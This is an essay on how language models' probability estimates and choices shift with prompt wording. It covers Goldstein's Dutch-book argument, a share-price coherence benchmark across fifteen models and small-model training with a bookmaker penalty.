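Some prompts teach a model a task through a few examples, and in 2022 Yao Lu and colleagues studied how the order of those examples affects the model's answers. Examples drawn independently from one rule are exchangeable, so a Bayesian would learn nothing about the rule from their order. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that Melanie Sclar and colleagues showed in 2024 that open models can be highly sensitive to formatting changes that preserve meaning.

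More recent measurements vary widely. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between examples can shift accuracy by 30 percentage points. It also cites a 2024 finding that models given hundreds of examples become much less sensitive to the order of the examples. In *KairosAgent* (2026), a paper on a forecasting agent, rewording the tool-use instructions changed the agent's reasoning accuracy by +0.17, −1.95 and +1.71 points in three domains.

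If accuracy shifts by 30 points, the model changed its answers to at least 30% of the questions. Many answers can change with little shift in accuracy if about as many become right as become wrong. Neither accuracy nor the number of changed answers measures probabilities, so a model's confidence could change a lot while its answers all stay the same.

### Goldstein's argument

Better training might seem able to remove this sensitivity. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that some incoherence would remain in any next-word predictor. His argument needs four premises:

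1. The model chooses its answer from a probability distribution over possible answers, either by taking the most probable one or by sampling.
2. The distribution is *semantically coherent*, meaning that the probabilities of answers to different questions come from one underlying view of the propositions involved.
3. The model is sufficiently uncertain about claims of likelihood or preference. No single hypothesis has half of the probability, and the rival hypotheses disagree in the right pattern.
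4. Each question comes in a separate conversation, so the model can't see its other answers.

Suppose someone asks for three probabilities: that a key failed because the lock was replaced, that it failed because it was bent, and that one or the other happened, where the two explanations exclude each other. With Goldstein's numbers, the model divides its probability among three hypotheses, each coherent.

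| Hypothesis | Its probability | Replaced lock | Bent key | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most probable answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

When asked about the replaced lock, the model answers 30% because it gives that answer a probability of 0.4, more than any other. It answers 40% for the bent key for the same reason. But hypotheses 2 and 3 both give 30% in the last column, so that answer has a probability of 0.6 and the model chooses it. If the model trades bets that pay $100 at these prices, it will pay $30 and $40 for bets on the two explanations and sell a bet on either one for $30. The payouts cancel whatever happened, so the model loses $40. A person with the same uncertainty would average the hypotheses and get 21%, 25% and 46%, where the first two add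 up to the third.

Preferences can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to the ranking A > B > C, and 0.2 each to B > C > A, C > A > B, and C > B > A. It will then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with a probability of 0.6. This is the paradox of majority voting, with rankings in place of voters. A trader could charge the model a small fee for each swap and bring it back to the option it started with. If the model's answers are sampled, its answers to a single question may also contradict each other.

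Goldstein considers how a model might avoid the problem by giving up semantic coherence. It could set its answers about the lock and the key first, then adjust its answer about "either the lock or the key" to fit them. He replies that the model would then predict text less accurately, because people who accept one explanation usually also accept that one or the other is true.

### Agents that reason, use tools or remember

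The fourth premise matters most for agents. Goldstein accepts that his argument doesn't rule out coherence within a single conversation. A model that has already said 30% and 40% can read those answers and say 70%. He compares this to resolute choice, or sticking to an earlier plan. An agent can therefore stay coherent this way as long as its history contains its earlier answers, but not once a new session or a poor summary has dropped them.

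Reasoning before answering, which Goldstein doesn't discuss, weakens his premise about uncertainty. He defends that premise by pointing out that training penalises extreme predictions and that text about likelihoods is as varied as any other text. Yet a reasoning model can write out the calculation over the three hypotheses. After "0.4 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 =", the next number is almost certainly 21, and predicting it with near certainty doesn't reduce accuracy. Training on reward can also favour a nearly certain answer.

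But reasoning may only move the uncertainty to an earlier stage. If the model writes down different hypotheses or weights in different sessions, its final answers will vary too, and Goldstein's argument applies to those answers. A calculator removes arithmetic errors but not this variation. It would help more if the agent recorded its estimates in a file and read that file before giving new ones, because separate sessions would then share their answers. So the argument identifies a risk for agents whose sessions don't share a record, but it doesn't show that every agent built on a language model must be exploitable.

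In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) reviews mixed evidence on whether reasoning makes models more coherent. Tak and colleagues found that models using more reasoning tokens followed the axioms of expected utility much more closely. Paleka and colleagues found substantial inconsistencies between related forecasts even in models that reasoned at length.

Goldstein suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources from a rogue AI. He says this might fail against a system that remembered the earlier trades.

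### Whether a model ought to be coherent

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked about the replaced lock, 0.4 when asked about the bent key and 0.8 when asked whether it was either one. If it always gives the most probable answer, it answers "no", "no" and "yes", which contradict one another. But Hofweber and colleagues measure strength of belief by the share of "yes" among affirmative and negative answers, and by that measure the model is coherent, since 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Goldstein replies that these probabilities aren't beliefs, because the model just produces whatever text is probable and the probabilities don't combine with desires to produce actions.

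Hofweber and colleagues also distinguish being irrational from being *arational*, or not subject to rational standards, like a toaster. They consider models trained only to predict text arational. Such a model is supposed to match its training text, which contradicts itself, so its probabilities need not be coherent. Rational standards do apply to a model with further training for truthfulness, because incoherent probabilities are needlessly far from the truth.

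Their argument for this relies on James Joyce's 1998 proof that, for every incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is more accurate whatever turns out to be true. For the model that gave 0.70 to the lock having changed and 0.60 to its being the same, the squared errors add up to 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45 if the lock has changed and 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65 if it hasn't. Lowering both probabilities by 0.15, to 0.55 and 0.45, makes them coherent and reduces the totals to 0.405 and 0.605, so the new pair is more accurate in either case.

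An incoherent answer from a model trained to be truthful is still hard to interpret, because the model also learned from contradictory text. Hofweber and colleagues describe an experiment on models trained from scratch on data with a known amount of contradiction. The models' internal probabilities appeared to reflect that amount, so ordinary models may have learned some of their incoherence from their training text.

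Hofweber and colleagues concluded in 2024 that Bayesian norms for updating did not yet apply to language models, because it was unclear what would count as a model's evidence. This reason is less convincing for an agent with tools. When a command returns "file not found", the result depends on the state of the world, and the agent has to respond to it correctly to complete its task. If the agent's training rewarded such responses, it seems reasonable to treat the result as evidence.

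### Dutch books on share prices

Researchers can measure how far a model is from being coherent, whether or not it ought to be. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave models the previous 60 daily returns of a share and asked about the next day's return. They divided possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation on either side. These ranges combine to form 14 events, such as "the return is in the lowest range" or "the return is not in the lowest range". The models answered each question in a separate session, for 100 combinations of share and date from August to December 2025.

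A linear program then found the bets that guaranteed the largest profit at the model's prices. Write $p_i$ for the model's probability of event $i$, and $b_i$ for the stake on it, with a negative stake for a bet against it. Let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The guaranteed profit is

$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\;\min_j\;\sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i).$$

The program searches for the bets with the best worst-case outcome, with a total stake of at most 1. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a share's return falling in the range just below zero, 0.3833 to the range just above, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The first two probabilities add up to only 0.7833. Staking a third on each of the three bets earns 0.0111 whatever the share's return. Andrews and Sarkar prove that this profit equals the smallest adjustment that makes the forecasts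 coherent, measured by the largest change to any one probability. In this case, moving each of the three probabilities by 1.1 percentage points makes them coherent.

All fifteen models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, were exploitable. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could account for a profit of at most 0.00005. Accuracy varied much less, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, though the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

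GPT-OSS-120B's figure is small, but it is an average over simple questions. Adding questions about two shares at once raised the profit by 0.0024. Questions about a single day two, five or ten years ahead gave averages between 0.007 and 0.008.

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the prompt for this one model, keeping the same fourteen events:

| Change to the prompt | Effect on the guaranteed profit |
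|---|---|
| Adds the share of past returns in each range | Falls |
| Tells the model to count those returns and start from the proportions | Rises by a large amount |
| Names the company | Rises slightly |
| Names the company and adds a news headline | Rises by a large amount |
| Asks about an event and its opposite together | Falls |
| Asks about all fourteen events together | Falls almost to zero |

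Irrelevant remarks from the user also made the forecasts less coherent, in some cases by a factor of about ten. One of the most damaging was "my gut says the probability is around 70%". Here it is partly reasonable to treat the wording as evidence. Each session contained a different question, so the user's gut feeling was about a different event each time, and a model that gave it some weight would raise all fourteen probabilities. The model should still have given it little weight, because the user also admitted to knowing little about forecasting. "I had coffee this morning" and "My phone battery is at 70%" are not evidence about any of the events, but they also increased the profit significantly.

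These results also help to test Goldstein's explanation. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions for 95% of the questions. An answer with a probability of two thirds would appear five times in a row only about 13% of the time, so nearly all the model's usual answers must have a probability above two thirds. If three related questions each have a usual answer that probable, the chances of getting a different answer to each add up to less than one, so some single hypothesis must give all three usual answers. If the model were semantically coherent, that hypothesis would be coherent and the three answers would fit together. They often didn't, so the likelier fault is that GPT-OSS-120B isn't semantically coherent. Goldstein's argument doesn't imply that this kind of fault is permanent.

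### Training for coherence across questions

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews proposes using the size of a Dutch book as a penalty in training. The size depends only on the model's answers, so the developer wouldn't need to know what actually happened. The developer would start with a formal problem, write several descriptions of it, and penalise inconsistencies between the model's answers to them. Within each batch, the model would keep one role, such as "weather forecaster", because answers given in different roles don't obviously have to agree.

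Andrews proposes similar penalties for choices. One uses a theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito to check whether an agent's investments could all come from a single set of probabilities and a single utility function. This could reveal an agent whose probabilities and preferences are each coherent but whose choices don't combine them properly. Andrews warns that a model could pass such tests and still have terrible beliefs and goals. His paper reports no training experiments.

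Dragonevskiy has trained small models in this way. Before training, he asked four models the same questions in a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format. The guaranteed profit from the difference averaged 0.151 for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 0.064 for the 7-billion-parameter version. Since half the stake goes on each side, the average gaps between the two probabilities were about 0.30 and 0.13. He had not planned to focus on this comparison, and his planned measure, which stayed within one format, had found very little incoherence in these models.

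He then trained the smallest model with a penalty equal to the bookmaker's profit. In half of the first runs, the model became more coherent but less accurate, either by giving everything a probability near 0.5 or by adopting extreme beliefs that agreed with one another but not with the facts. Also penalizing wrong answers to questions with known answers mostly solved this. The table compares ordinary training on facts with training on the bookmaker penalty alone and on both penalties together.

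| Training | Profit between formats | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 0.116 | 83.2% |
| Facts and accuracy penalty | 0.137 | – |
| Facts, accuracy penalty and bookmaker penalty | 0.041 | 84.8% |

Training with the accuracy penalty alone did not make answers any more consistent across formats, so the improvement came from the bookmaker penalty. In another small model, Phi-3.5, training on sentences with "it is not the case that" also helped greatly on sentences with "it is false that", a phrase not used in training. The method was less reliable in the 7-billion-parameter model, where one of four runs collapsed, though a few later runs with other settings did not collapse.

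This evidence is promising but limited. Dragonevskiy worked alone, without outside review, and the test questions came from the same templates as the training questions. At 7 billion parameters, the original model was almost certain of most of its answers, so low incoherence at that size could reflect overconfidence. Coherence may also improve indirectly. Andrews cites a finding by Chandak and colleagues that rewarding a model for accurate forecasts reduced its inconsistencies, even though they didn't train for consistency.

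### One situation, two plans

An agent sensitive to wording can abandon a plan without learning anything new. At the chest, using the hammer after two failures is the better choice if the agent gives the changed world a probability above 0.444. Suppose the agent gives it 0.735 after reading "the key failed twice" but 0.40 after reading "key: 2 attempts, 0 successes". It will use the hammer after the first description and try the key again after the second. If the two descriptions are equally likely, its chance of opening the chest falls from 0.964 to 0.928. The agent is still following a single, fixed policy that maps each description to an action, but that policy isn't ex ante optimal.

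The description can also change during a task. A program may replace a detailed log with a summary, or one agent may hand its work to another in different words. An agent that paid to swap its key for a hammer could then pay to swap back, even though the evidence about the lock hadn't changed. Reading its earlier decision might stop it, as in Goldstein's single conversation, but only if the summary mentions that decision.

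Asking about every possibility at once made GPT-OSS-120B almost coherent, so an agent might do better if it listed the possible explanations and estimated their probabilities together before acting. But the researchers supplied the fourteen events. In an unfamiliar situation, the agent would have to work out itself which possibilities are related and whether two descriptions refer to the same thing.

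Models may also be more sensitive to wording in unfamiliar situations. In Dragonevskiy's 7-billion-parameter model, rewording and negation produced almost no profit on questions about capital cities, but nearly the maximum profit on questions about the heights of mountains and the lengths of rivers, which the model knew less well. If an event never occurs in training, the training loss can't ensure that a model draws the same conclusion from "the chest swung open by itself" and "the chest opened, though nobody had touched it".
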